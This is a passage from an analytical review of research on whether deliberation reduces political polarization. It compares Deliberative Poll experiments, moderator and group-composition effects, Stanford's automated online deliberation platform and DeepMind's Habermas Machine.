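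Much of this reassuring evidence comes from people with a stake in the method. According to Stanford University, Fishkin owns the trademark on Deliberative Polling, fees from the trademark support his research center, and Luskin is a research advisor there. Siu was the center's deputy director when she published her analysis. Luskin and his coauthors have made their data public, so others can check the calculations, but outsiders might have chosen different tests or been less ready to read near-zero averages as a sign of good deliberation. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* reports further evidence from a field experiment on US fiscal policy, in which people were randomly assigned to small discussion groups. The results were inconsistent with the law of group polarization.

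### Where the two sides disagree

The Colorado experiment studied like-minded groups and the 21 polls studied randomly mixed ones, so their findings don't contradict each other. Sunstein had already acknowledged in 2000 that Fishkin's groups didn't systematically polarize. He gave four reasons: the groups made no collective decision, they had a moderator, they were diverse, and they received written arguments for both sides.

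Luskin and his coauthors give a similar explanation, though they put more weight on discouraging people from announcing which policy they prefer. The best-known critic of group deliberation and the method's developers largely agree about why it avoids polarization, which is encouraging, but they were explaining results they already had, and neither had varied the conditions one at a time. Other researchers have since given like-minded groups rules and moderators to test whether those are enough to prevent polarization.

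The real conflict concerns mixed groups that lean one way. Sunstein's law predicts that they will become more extreme, but in the Deliberative Polls they did so less than half the time. Some of Sunstein's own examples also contradict it. In one American poll, support for making divorce harder to get rose from a minority of 36% to a majority of 57%. Group polarization therefore does not hold as a general law of deliberation.

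Sunstein could reply that random groups discussing a contested issue often start near the middle of the scale, where groups in Stoner's experiments hardly shifted. The near-zero average could therefore hide polarization in the groups that leaned strongly. Luskin and his coauthors leave open why some groups polarized and others didn't. Comparing strongly leaning groups with evenly divided ones would test the law better than the overall average does.

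Sunstein points out that a balanced briefing, by giving both sides equal space, should shrink large majorities whatever the merits. If there were nine good arguments for the imaginary power station and three against, a briefing with three on each side would pull supporters toward the middle by leaving out most of their case. Some of the slight moderation in the polls could therefore have come from the format rather than from better judgment.

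Part of the remaining disagreement is over the definition of deliberation. Like Sunstein, Luskin and his coauthors expect everyday political talk to polarize people, but they don't consider most of it deliberation. They suggest judging a format by how little it homogenizes, polarizes or favors the advantaged. That is a sensible check on a new format, but it can't also be evidence that deliberation is safe, because any discussion that drove people to extremes wouldn't count as deliberation.

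## Which conditions decide the outcome: information, group composition and facilitation

A 2023 review of 80 papers, which Goyal and colleagues cite, found that about half reported more polarization after deliberation and about half reported less. This split probably means that the effect depends on the details of the deliberation, not that deliberation has no effect. Karpowitz and Mendelberg, in *An Experimental Approach to Citizen Deliberation*, argue that experimenters should ask under what conditions deliberation works instead of whether it works.

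A Deliberative Poll gives mixed groups balanced information and a moderator, and doesn't ask them to reach a joint decision, so its success doesn't show which of these conditions matter. Few researchers have varied the conditions separately, and they mostly measured whether opinions changed or groups became more extreme rather than whether the party gap narrowed, so their results are only indirect evidence about depolarization.

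### Is a balanced briefing enough?

If the briefing materials produced most of deliberation's effects, organizers could send them to everyone and skip the weekend meeting. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) tested this during a Deliberative Poll near New Haven, Connecticut. The 133 participants considered two local issues: the level of service at the airport, and whether towns should share the property tax they collect from new businesses. Everyone received a briefing on both. In the first session, eight randomly chosen groups discussed the airport while the other eight discussed tax sharing. They all then answered questions about both issues before switching. Each half served as a control group for the other because it had read the same material and come to the same event but hadn't yet formally discussed the other half's issue.

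On tax sharing, the formal sessions accounted for most of the change. The researchers scored opinions from −1 (towns keep all the revenue) to +1 (towns share it voluntarily or with state incentives). Groups that had discussed the issue moved 0.313 toward sharing, while groups that had only received the briefing moved 0.012 away from it. After those groups had their own discussion, they moved 0.318 toward sharing.

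On the airport, by contrast, groups that discussed it moved 0.168 away from expansion and the others moved 0.085, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither half moved much afterwards. Most of this small change seems to have happened before the weekend, while people read the briefing and talked to friends and family.

The researchers' explanation is that people already knew about the airport. The main local newspaper had run 74 articles on it in the previous year and had mentioned tax sharing only seven times. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* also reports that, across seven Deliberative Polls, opinions changed less where participants knew more beforehand (a correlation of −0.61). This is discouraging for efforts to depolarize national politics, where the most divisive issues tend to be the most familiar. But participants in Dallas moved a long way on immigration, already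 a familiar issue in 2019, perhaps because people can hear a lot about an issue without hearing both sides of it.

Discussion in New Haven also produced a kind of agreement that the party gap doesn't capture. Preferences are "single-peaked" if the options can go in one order, such as left to right, so that everybody likes an option less the further it is from their favorite. Suppose four people rank three options x-y-z, z-y-x, y-x-z and y-z-x. All four rankings fit the order x, y, z. A fifth person, who ranks them x-z-y, doesn't fit, because they prefer the far end to the middle. No other order fits all five. The researchers used this measure:

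S = largest number of people whose rankings fit one order ÷ total number of people

In the example, S is 4/5 = 0.8. By the midpoint survey, S for tax sharing had risen by 0.21 in the groups that had discussed it and by 0.07 in the others. People can have a high S and still disagree completely about which option is best, but they share an understanding of how the options relate to each other, which makes it easier to find one that a majority prefers to every alternative.

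Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, ran a much larger test in Tanzania, where companies had recently discovered natural gas. They surveyed 2,001 adults across the country and showed 702 of them, chosen at random, a half-hour video of arguments for and against various ways of using the gas. They then invited 401 randomly chosen viewers to a two-day Deliberative Poll in Dar es Salaam, and 370 came. Interviewers surveyed everyone again by phone some weeks later. The table gives the effects, in standard deviations, relative to people in areas where nobody saw the video.

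| Outcome | Video only | Video and deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Support for exporting the gas | −0.02 | +0.27 |
| Support for saving the revenue | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| Support for cash payments to citizens | −0.01 | −0.29 |
| Support for spending on social services | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Support for transparency | +0.02 | +0.14 |
| Knowledge about the gas | +0.13 | +0.33 |

People learned something from the video, but it had no detectable effect on any policy opinion. These estimates also avoid the main weakness of the Dallas results because they include everyone the researchers invited, even the 31 who did not attend.

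The Tanzanian results include gaps between social groups but not between parties. Deliberation appeared to narrow one of these gaps and open another. Richer people were initially less keen on cash payments, and deliberation moved poorer people closer to their view, although this result is not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. On transparency, men and women began with similar views but ended further apart because men became more supportive.

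Neither experiment fully tests the effect of information, because the video lasted only half an hour, while the meetings lasted two days and, in both places, included question-and-answer sessions with experts. The results are good evidence that a short briefing isn't enough, but they can't show whether the meetings had more effect because participants talked with other citizens, questioned experts or simply spent more time on the subject.

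The philosopher Robert Goodin has argued that conversation is useful mainly because it prompts thinking that people could, in principle, do alone. In a citizens' jury he studied with Niemeyer, attitudes changed most before the jurors began their discussions, although the study had no control group. The experiment with two US senators' constituents, reported in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation* (Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023), tested the idea properly by comparing people who deliberated alone with online discussion groups and an information-only group. Those who deliberated alone completed a questionnaire that made them watch the same videos and face the same trade-offs as the discussion groups. The information-only group could skip the material.

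Deliberating alone had clear benefits over merely having access to the information, and deliberating with others had almost twice the effect. The benefits were in satisfaction, knowledge, emotions, civic attitudes and people's own sense that they had changed their minds, so the result doesn't show whether opposing camps got closer. It is still relevant to an AI that talks with one person at a time, because it suggests that well-prompted solitary thinking can provide some, but not all, of the benefits of deliberating with others.

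### Does it matter who is in the group?

On 26 June 2010, an all-day event on how to cut the federal deficit drew 2,793 Americans in 19 cities. They sat at 339 tables, usually of about ten people. The organizers handed out shuffled table numbers at the door, so chance alone made some tables more conservative, more liberal or more mixed than others. Every table had a trained moderator and balanced reading material.

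*When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, by Kevin Esterling, Archon Fung and Taeku Lee, found that people at the event moved toward the leaning of their table, and that the effect on moderates was large. But conservatives at conservative tables and liberals at liberal tables were not influenced more by their tablemates than other participants were. The researchers conclude that the law of group polarization, which predicts that a group has extra influence on people who already agree with it, did not apply. They found the same pattern at an earlier event about health care in California.

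The test is narrower than the conclusion suggests. If everyone at a conservative table moves to the right, the table's average may well move right too, which is group polarization on the usual measure. The experiment is evidence against a runaway effect among like-minded people, but weaker evidence that the average views at lopsided tables did not shift.

People who found the discussion informative tended to move toward the other side's policies, with liberals becoming more favorable to spending cuts and conservatives to taxing the rich. However, liberals at more diverse tables seemed to become slightly more liberal, although the estimate is too uncertain to be strong evidence.

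Other experiments found no effect of group composition. Farrar, Green and colleagues (2009), in *Does Discussion Group Composition Affect Policy Preferences?*, randomly assigned participants to groups in three Deliberative Polls and found no sign that people's opinions depended on their discussion partners' initial opinions. In Tanzania, too, the initial opinions of other group members had no consistent effect. But with only 25 groups at a time, those estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

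Part of the conflict may come from measurement. A single survey answer is noisy, which can hide real persuasion. Esterling and his coauthors instead estimated each person's underlying left-right position from several answers. When they applied the 2009 study's simpler method to their own data, only two of the six deficit proposals showed an effect of group composition, and neither remained significant after correction for multiple tests. So the earlier null results don't show that composition is irrelevant.

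Random seating rarely produces enclaves, or groups of like-minded people. In spring 2012, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä created some deliberately. They asked a random sample of Finns about immigration, then randomly assigned people to either a group that shared their view or a mixed one. A trained facilitator led every group. Lindell (2023), in *Internal dynamics at work*, counts this experiment among those suggesting that discussion norms, trained moderators and balanced information can counteract polarization. The contrast with the Colorado experiment suggests that like-minded groups polarize mainly when they lack such safeguards.

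Deliberating in a mixed group wasn't clearly a better experience either. In two Finnish experiments comparing like-minded and mixed groups, Grönlund, Herne and Strandberg found no support for their expectation that people would feel most heard and respected where there was a moderate amount of disagreement.

A group can also have a good mix of opinions and still lack the people whom the decision would affect. Lindell describes a Finnish study she coauthored, in which having an immigrant in the group influenced the other members' opinions about immigration. Few immigrants took part, which the study identified as an important reason why some opinions polarized in an anti-immigrant direction. In Dallas, where many participants talked about undocumented relatives or acquaintances, opinions on immigration moved the other way. The two events differed too much for a clean comparison, but both suggest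 that balancing the number of people on each side isn't all that matters in composing a group.

### Moderators and rules

Since all the Finnish groups had facilitators, that experiment couldn't show what would have happened without them. In *Do Discussions in Like-Minded Groups Necessarily Lead to More Extreme Opinions?*, Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019) gave some like-minded groups a facilitator and rules for respectful, reasoned discussion, and let others talk freely. Only the groups that talked freely became more extreme.

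This is the most direct evidence that the way people talk can offset the effect of a one-sided group, but it comes from one experiment. The groups also received the facilitator and the rules together, so their effects can't be separated. If the rules produced the result, a printed card or a line of text on a screen might be enough. If the facilitator did, a machine would have to notice when somebody has been silent or when nobody has mentioned the opposing argument. The random-composition experiments don't separate these effects either. J-PAL, a research center that summarizes randomized trials, notes that the 2009 study couldn't isolate which features of the Deliberative Polls had prevented conformity. Researchers have also compared human moderators with software, but those comparisons don't show what happens without a moderator.

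Moderators may also do harm by steering the group. An earlier study of public meetings about oil revenue in São Tomé and Príncipe found that outcomes depended heavily on who led the discussions. Sandefur and colleagues therefore assigned facilitators to groups at random in Tanzania and recorded the facilitators' own opinions first. The facilitators had the usual instructions to stay neutral, and their opinions had almost no relationship to what participants thought afterwards (coefficient 0.023, statistically indistinguishable from zero).

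The researchers also asked the facilitators to summarize their groups' views. The summaries closely matched the participants' private answers and were not slanted toward the facilitators' own preferences. Anyone using a language model to summarize a discussion could likewise compare its summaries with what the participants say in private.

The two African studies came to different conclusions about leaders, but they used different formats. The Tanzanian groups didn't have to reach a consensus, and participants gave their final answers individually. Either of these features, or the facilitators' training, could have protected participants from a persuasive leader.

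### Private answers or a joint decision

Luskin and colleagues accept that deliberation may include a collective decision but warn that making one could alter the effects of discussion. The evidence for this is mostly circumstantial. The groups that shifted most clearly, the mock juries and the Colorado enclaves, were trying to reach a joint verdict, whereas participants in Deliberative Polls are not asked for one. But all three also differ in their members, information and moderators, so seeking a verdict may have contributed little to the shifts.

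Letting people give their final answers in private is a separate safeguard from not requiring the group to agree. In Colorado, privacy alone did not stop the groups from polarizing.

The effect of a decision rule can also depend on the group's composition. *Political Deliberation* (Myers and Mendelberg, 2013) describes an experiment by Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker that varied both the rule and the number of women in the group. Women were at much less of a disadvantage when they formed a large majority and the group decided by majority vote, or when there were few of them and the decision had to be unanimous. The unanimity rule presumably helped because nobody can ignore a minority whose consent they need. Testing the two rules only in groups with equal numbers of men and women would not have shown this pattern.

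A cleaner test for polarization would give mixed groups the same briefing and moderators, ask half of the groups to agree on a text, and compare the gaps between parties in private answers across the two sets of groups. If seeking agreement itself creates pressure to conform, AI mediators that seek agreement would have to overcome a problem that Deliberative Polls avoid.

### What changes when the average doesn't

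Goyal and his coauthors ask whether the usual measures miss much of what deliberation does. Their January 2026 analysis covers two online Deliberative Polls that Stanford ran with Meta. The 2022 poll, on safety in virtual worlds, had 6,342 participants in 32 countries, and the 2023 poll, on generative AI, had 1,529.

The spread of opinion narrowed on almost every question among controls, but among participants it narrowed on some questions and widened on others, including 28 of the 71 in 2022. Judged by spread alone, deliberation seems to bring people together on some subjects and drive them apart on others. The results for opinion mixing were more consistent. Participants changed places relative to one another more than controls did on 110 of the 115 questions.

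The difference is reliable but small. In 2022, the median Kendall's tau was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for controls, which means that about 38% of pairs of participants and about 35% of pairs of controls swapped their order between surveys. Most of the reshuffling would therefore have happened without deliberation, and the participants' reading could account for some of the rest. The researchers also left identity out of their analysis, so it can't show whether opposing camps moved closer.

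At a 2021 event with 38 American colleges and universities, 617 people discussed political and economic reforms in 116 groups. To learn what moved people, researchers used a language model to rate 6,232 statements for how far they supported the proposal, how well they justified their position and whether they added anything new. Where statements were one point more supportive on a 0–2 scale, the group's average opinion rose by 1.60 points more on a 0–10 scale. Even people who had said nothing about that proposal moved by 1.19 points. The relationship was stronger where speakers justified their positions better, but novelty made no detectable difference.

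The novelty result is surprising if groups change their minds because members hear arguments that are new to them. But the model rated whether a point was new to the discussion, and members may already have known it from the briefing everyone received. The justification score depended on whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes", so a moving story about one person could score as highly as careful evidence.

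Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, recorded who said what to whom at another deliberative event and found that well-justified arguments in direct exchanges between participants consistently predicted changes of opinion. Direct exchange may well help, but the results for silent participants in the 2021 event suggest that it isn't essential. Both studies are observational, and people already won over by the briefing will make better arguments for the proposal and rate it more highly afterwards, even if the discussion persuaded nobody. An experiment would have to randomize which arguments each group hears, which is hard with human speakers and fairly easy with software.

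### The conditions compared

Some conditions have not been tested separately. Farrar and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of small-group discussion in New Haven from that of the expert panels, and Lindell finds surprisingly little research on what experts contribute to citizen deliberation. None of these experiments compared a balanced briefing with a slanted one, or private final answers with public ones. The ratings in the table cover evidence on opinion change and movement toward extremes. Evidence on the party gap is weaker in every row.

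| Condition | What it appears to do | Strength of evidence | What a machine would have to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced information | Teaches people facts, but a short briefing changes few opinions by itself | Fairly strong that a short briefing is not enough; the effect of balance is untested | An accurate account of each side's best arguments, with an outside check for slant |
| Discussion combined with expert panels | Changes opinions, especially on unfamiliar issues | Fairly strong for the combination; nobody has separated the parts | Real exchange between people who disagree, and reliable answers to their questions |
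| Mixed groups | Bring in opposing arguments and stop one side from setting the group's direction | Moderate; experiments disagree about how strongly a group pulls its members | Opinions from real opponents and from people whom the decision affects |
| Moderator and rules | Can keep like-minded groups from becoming more extreme | Limited; one direct experiment, which varied both together | Fair turns, prompts for missing arguments and no opinions of its own |
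| No required group decision | May reduce pressure to conform | Weak; mostly comparisons between very different events | Discussion that doesn't push for agreement, which is hard to combine with drafting a joint statement |
| Private final answers | Let people disagree with their group at no social cost, but don't stop enclaves from polarizing | Weak; untested separately | Confidential surveys whose answers other participants never see |
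| Well-justified arguments | Go together with larger changes of opinion | Limited; observational studies only | Requests for reasons and evidence, and a way to tell evidence from a good story |

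## The case that software can run the discussion

Moderators in a Deliberative Poll are meant to do very little, because the substance comes from the briefing, the experts and the other participants. The builders of the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform argue that if the design produces most of the effect, software can take over the moderator's role while citizens still talk to each other.

Gelauff and colleagues, who developed the platform, matched each of Stanford's instructions for human moderators with a feature of the software. For example, moderators may not take a show of hands, so the platform's polls are anonymous and cover only procedure. The platform shows no moderator character on the screen because the builders want each group to run its own conversation instead of deferring to somebody. They began in 2018 with a simple exchange of arguments between equals and added rules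 when pilots showed that groups needed them.

### From arrival to the expert panel

Participants join a video meeting through a web browser. The software randomly assigns those who have arrived to rooms, ideally of 8 to 15 people. Latecomers can end up together in the last rooms, which makes the assignment slightly less random. After a recorded explanation of the controls, people introduce themselves and turn to the first proposal. The arguments for and against it stay on the screen while they talk.

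One person speaks at a time, for up to 45 seconds, while everyone else is muted. To speak next, people click a button to join a queue that the whole room can see. Anyone can break in for 15 seconds, which people mostly do to report a sound problem or ask for a clarification. The builders tried a queue that divided speaking time slightly more evenly, but chose the simple one because people could see how it worked.

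If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, the software prompts everyone to say something. It also privately prompts anyone who has been silent for about three minutes, which a human moderator can't easily do in a room full of people. Some of these prompts ask what the person thinks about the listed argument the group has discussed least.

The group decides when to move on from a proposal. Any member can start a private poll, which passes if at least two people vote to move on and they make up more than half of those who respond. The software reminds the group of this option when 90% and 100% of the allotted time has passed. At 120% it ends the discussion, because groups in early pilots needed some help to finish on time.

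In the last 15 minutes, the group prepares its questions for the experts. Each member can propose one, and everyone ranks the proposals. The software combines the rankings with a Borda count. If there are six questions, each member's top choice gets five points, the next gets four and the last gets none. Members then suggest improvements to the leading questions and choose two of them in two more rounds of ranking. Choosing the second question in a separate round makes the group less likely to send the experts the same question twice.

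In an hour-long session, the questions take 15 minutes and the recorded instructions about five, which leaves ten people around four minutes each, or five full turns. The queue can also delay a direct reply to the last speaker by three minutes if four people are already waiting. This delay might matter because Westwood found that well-justified arguments in direct exchanges predicted changes of opinion.

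### Which parts use AI

Ordinary rules run most of the session, although the platform's developers call it "AI-assisted". The queue, the time limits, the triggers for prompts and the votes on moving on would work without machine learning. AI models transcribe the discussion, estimate whether a remark is relevant or abusive, and track which arguments have come up. After the session, an algorithm groups similar questions from different rooms so that the experts can start answering within minutes. The organizers can use participants' own wording or have a model write one question for each group.

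Humans still supervise the discussions. If the software flags a remark as abusive, it polls the other members of the room and sends the result to a supervisor, who can mute or remove the speaker. Supervisors can also watch any room unseen, and a help desk handles technical problems.

No model on the platform summarizes the group's views or suggests a compromise. The evidence therefore mostly concerns queues, timers and balanced agendas, and provides little information about whether a language model could moderate using its own judgment.

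The software cannot ask for arguments that the briefing left out, as moderators in Dallas did. It can prompt people only about arguments already on the organizers' list. Because every room gets the same list, any slant in it affects every group, while a biased human moderator affects only one group at a time.

The builders have an unusually good way to test which prompts work, because the software skips some at random. Comparing what happens when it sends a prompt with what happens when it skips one shows whether prompts get people to speak. The same method could test whether mentioning a neglected argument changes anyone's opinion, which is more relevant to depolarization.

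### Comparisons with human moderators

The first claim that the platform could match human moderators came from Japan. *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023) compared a Deliberative Poll on the platform with an earlier in-person one. Participants in the two polls were about equally satisfied, and there were preliminary signs that men and women took part more equally online.

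But the two events were eight years apart. Siu and Wakao's *Effectiveness of Deliberation Using AI-Assisted Online Platform* explains that people from across Japan discussed national energy policy in 2012, while Tokyo residents discussed solar power in 2020. The 2012 event also came only a year after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Any difference or similarity in the results could have come from the topic, the people or the times. The "parity" is also in satisfaction and participation, neither of which shows whether opponents moved closer together.

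A much better test took place in Finland in November 2023. Researchers recruited 671 people from a random sample of 30,000 for a "Citizens' Parliament", which followed the Deliberative Poll format. Participants discussed four citizens' initiatives, two on drug policy and two on fuel prices and taxes. They were randomly assigned to meet in person with a human moderator, on Zoom with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform with no human moderator. Everyone had the same kind of briefing, discussion rules and access to experts, and talked in groups of about ten.

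Grönlund and Herne report in *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?* that in all three formats participants learned, and their opinions moved in the same direction and depolarized. Opinions changed by slightly different amounts, but they conclude that the format didn't affect the outcome. This is the strongest evidence for the builders' view. Comparing Zoom with the platform is especially useful because participants in both joined from home on a screen, so physical distance can't explain a difference in results.

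*Nepalis Deliberate* (Reul, Rana and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 trial in Nepal under harder technical conditions. The 268 people assigned to the platform discussed agricultural policy by audio only, with a different procedure for the final phase. According to Gelauff and colleagues, the Finnish findings "mostly hold" there. This is encouraging for places with slow internet, but it mainly concerns shifts in opinion. A 90-minute session on farming is also a mild test of whether software can handle a bitter partisan dispute.

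The British innovation foundation Nesta tested whether people need to be in the same place to deliberate. Nesta's *We tested deliberation's biggest assumption. It didn't hold up* describes 36 workshops on AI in public services, half online and half in person, with 280 randomly assigned participants. Attitudes moved by similar amounts in both formats, an average of about 0.39 points on a 1-to-5 scale. People enjoyed the in-person workshops slightly more (9.26 out of 10, against 8.75). Human facilitators led all the workshops, so the experiment supports moving a discussion online but not removing the facilitator.

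Nesta's experiment detected a half-point gap in enjoyment, but it doesn't follow, as Nesta argues, that any difference it missed elsewhere is probably smaller. Attitudes and enjoyment were measured on different scales, and how small a difference an experiment can detect depends on how much people's answers to that question vary. Nesta also didn't measure polarization.

### How much could the Finnish trial have missed?

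Two formats can produce the same average shift in opinion but very different amounts of depolarization. Suppose one party starts at 8 and the other at 4, with equal numbers in each. In the first format, the party at 4 moves to 6 and the other stays at 8. In the second, both parties move up by one point. The average rises from 6 to 7 either way, but the gap between the parties falls from 4 to 2 in the first format and stays at 4 in the second.

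The Finnish researchers found depolarization in every format, but it is harder to say whether the amount was equal. In an earlier abstract for the same trial, Fishkin, Grönlund and colleagues predicted that opinion changes would not differ between formats. Researchers can fail to find a difference because there isn't one or because the trial had too few participants, so its size matters.

A rough calculation gives an idea of its precision. Let n be the number of people in each format and s the standard deviation of individual changes in opinion, and suppose that each format contains two equally large camps. The smallest difference between two formats that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is about:

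average opinion: 2.8 × s × √(2 ÷ n)

gap between camps: 2.8 × s × √(8 ÷ n)

Detecting a difference in the gap takes four times as many participants as detecting an equally large difference in average opinion, because the gap depends on two averages, each from only half the people.

The Finnish trial had 671 people in three formats, so n, the number of people per format, is about 224. In the 21 Deliberative Polls that Luskin and colleagues analyzed, individual answers changed by about 2 points on a ten-point scale, which suggests that s, the standard deviation of those changes, is around 2.5. On those assumptions, the trial could reliably detect a difference between formats of 0.7 points in average opinion, but a difference in the gap would have to be 1.3 points. In Dallas, the party gap narrowed by about 0.9 points on average. If one format had narrowed the gap by that much on a given question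 and another had not narrowed it at all, the Finnish trial would have had roughly an even chance of missing the difference.

The trial is still worth considering because averaging over several questions would make the comparison more precise, but "no difference" doesn't mean "exactly equal". Finland also has many parties, so it has no single party gap to compare with the American one. The reported depolarization concerns opinions about drugs and fuel. The surveys also covered affective polarization, but similar changes in opinion don't guarantee similar changes in feelings.

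Even a perfectly precise result could mean either that the software does the moderator's job well or that the moderator contributed little. Comparing the three formats can't show which, because none of them left people to talk without any moderation, and all had mixed groups, balanced information and experts. The distinction doesn't matter to an organizer who only wants to save money on an otherwise standard Deliberative Poll, but it matters to anyone who wants to use the software with like-minded groups, because in the earlier Finnish experiment with such groups, those without a facilitator or rules became more extreme.

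### America in One Room moves online

The evidence on American partisans comes from two later editions of America in One Room, both held entirely on the platform. In September 2021, 962 people in 104 small groups discussed climate and energy, while a control group of 661 only answered the questionnaires. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025), co-authored by Fishkin and Siu, reports that participants' opinions changed significantly on 66 of the 72 questions, nearly always toward doing more about climate change.

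Most of the movement came from Republicans, whose support for many proposals rose from around 35% to 55% or more. Democrats became more supportive of a new generation of nuclear power plants. A majority of Republicans still had doubts about a firm 2050 deadline for phasing out oil and natural gas.

The event and Dallas produced similar figures that measure different things. At the event, participants' opinions changed significantly more than the control group's on 22 of the 27 most polarized climate questions, which can happen without the parties getting any closer. In Dallas, the parties moved significantly closer on 20 of 26 polarized proposals. The climate questions also met a looser standard for polarization. Only nine met the criteria used in Dallas, which the researchers relaxed because results from nine questions were noisier.

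Better evidence of depolarization comes from averaging each person's answers to the 27 questions into a score from 0 (most favorable to climate action) to 10 (least favorable). *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* shows that participants who began on the skeptical side moved well toward the pro-action end, and the most skeptical moved furthest. The controls barely changed, apart from some reversion to the mean at the extremes. People who began slightly on the pro-action side became more favorable to action, which took them further from the middle. As with refugees in Dallas, the parties got closer mainly because both moved in the same direction and one moved further.

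The most skeptical participants also showed the largest increase in agreement with factual statements about climate change. People whose beliefs and worries changed more tended to change their policy opinions more, especially if they had deliberated. This is consistent with participants revising their opinions because of what they learned. But the researchers measured beliefs, worries and policy opinions at the same two times, so they can't tell which changed first.

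The next edition, in June 2023, covered voting rules and other reforms to American democracy. NORC's *Deliberative Poll on Democratic Reform* (2023) reports that nearly 600 people considered 76 proposals, with "significant depolarization" on several key issues. The organizers' *Follow Up Study* reports that support for restoring voting rights to people released from prison rose from 35% to 57% among Republicans and from 50% to 65% among all participants. Republicans started below the average and gained more, so the gap between them and the other participants must have shrunk. The gap also shrank on online voter registration and on letting party representatives challenge voters' eligibility, though part of the Republican shift had faded three months later.

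On other questions, both parties moved in the same direction by similar amounts. The *Follow Up Study* gives immediate results for both parties on four items, including two about ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates instead of choosing one.

| Share who agree, before → after | Democrats | Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who wants to vote should be able to | 80% → 93% | 72% → 90% | 8 → 3 points |
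| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 57% → 64% | 32% → 40% | 25 → 24 points |
| Make each state's chief electoral officer nonpartisan | 52% → 59% | 49% → 55% | 3 → 4 points |
| Ranked-choice voting better reflects the public's views | 57% → 71% | 33% → 36% | 24 → 35 points |

Agreement rose in both parties on all four items, but the gap between the parties shrank by more than a point on only one, a goal that most people in both parties already shared. On the last item, the gap grew by 11 points. These percentages measure the gap only roughly, because they miss shifts such as from strong to mild opposition, and the four items come from a long questionnaire. Still, a rise in support across parties is easy to mistake for depolarization, and the organizers don't always distinguish the two in their publicity.

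There is less evidence about feelings. In Stanford CDDRL's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues*, an interview with the organizers, Siu says that agreement with a statement about respecting the other side's point of view rose from 57% to 75%. The increase was larger among Democrats (49% to 73%) than among Republicans (73% to 84%). Siu also says that the America in One Room events have shown that deliberation can reduce affective polarization. But respecting an opponent's point of view differs from feeling warmly toward their party, and the interview doesn't compare the increase with the control group's. The climate paper doesn't report feelings about the other party either. The best thermometer evidence therefore comes from Dallas, where people met in person with human moderators.

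Some of the published figures also conflict. In the interview, Siu says satisfaction with American democracy rose from 27% to 54%, while Larry Diamond says it rose to 45%. Diamond is probably right, since NORC gives 54% as the share who were still dissatisfied. NORC also puts final support for online voter registration at 65%, but the *Follow Up Study* reports 56%. These conflicts don't overturn the general picture, but they are a reason to be careful with individual numbers from the 2023 event.

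### Thirty thousand participants

By December 2025, more than 30,000 people had deliberated on the platform, in 54 events with at least 100 participants and many smaller ones. Fishkin's center organized just over 50 in-person events between 1990 and 2017, which would total roughly 10,000 to 15,000 participants at the usual 200 to 300 per event. The largest online event was the 2022 poll with Meta that Goyal and colleagues analyzed, for which the organizers assigned 7,863 people to rooms.

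Kaisa Herne, one of the Finnish researchers, calls automated moderation "considerably less expensive" in *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*, published by the Finnish innovation fund Sitra. Organizers save on travel and venues, and they don't have to find and train a moderator for every group. They still have to recruit and pay participants, prepare the briefing and find experts, so the cost per person remains higher than that of running a website. Some of the 54 events were classroom exercises that were not designed to represent a population.

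Most of the people who evaluated the platform helped build it or develop the Deliberative Poll. Gelauff coauthored both the Japanese comparison and the Nepalese trial. Fishkin and Siu coauthored the Japanese comparison, the climate paper and the earlier abstract about the Finnish trial. Random assignment limits how much their interest in the outcome can affect the Finnish results, but researchers could still be quick to accept a finding of no difference. Nesta has no stake in Stanford's platform, but it sells its own.

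The online results also call for caution because people can leave a discussion by closing a browser window. Gelauff and colleagues acknowledge that attendance may be more volatile when joining takes so little commitment. They count 1,262 people assigned to at least one room for the 2021 climate event, but the published analysis covers 962. Nearly a quarter either dropped out or didn't complete both questionnaires. At the in-person event in Dallas, 526 people came and the analysis covers 523 of them. If people who disliked hearing the other side were more likely to leave the online event, the remaining participants would look more open to persuasion than the original group.

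## The case that an AI mediator can find common ground

Stanford's platform leaves the conclusions to the participants, whereas Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, drafts a statement that the whole group might support. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and their own opinions often moved closer together.

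The AI mediator also drafts a statement in seconds, while a human mediator needs several minutes, and a group can finish a question in about 15 minutes. A human can compete with it in a group of five, but the researchers think the AI mediator matters mainly because no human could handle a thousand written opinions.

### From private opinions to a joint statement

A group of up to five people considers a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately rates their agreement and writes a few sentences explaining their view. A generative language model then drafts candidate statements, for example 32, from these written opinions. A second language model, the reward model, predicts how much each person would agree with each draft, based on what that person wrote. The system uses these predictions to rank the drafts for each person, then combines the rankings as in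 an election.

The group members rank the most successful drafts and write critiques of the winner. The machine uses the critiques to write revised statements, which the members rank. They then choose between the original winner and the winning revision. They also rate their own position again, which shows whether anyone has changed their mind.

The reward model learned from rankings that participants gave in earlier sessions. *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the online forum LessWrong, describes the method. The model gives each statement a score r for each person, and training adjusts the scores to fit this formula:

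probability of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives 73%. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed. The reward model was small and dated, yet it predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model with no special training for the task. Gemini 1.5 Pro is also old now, so the comparison may not hold for current models.

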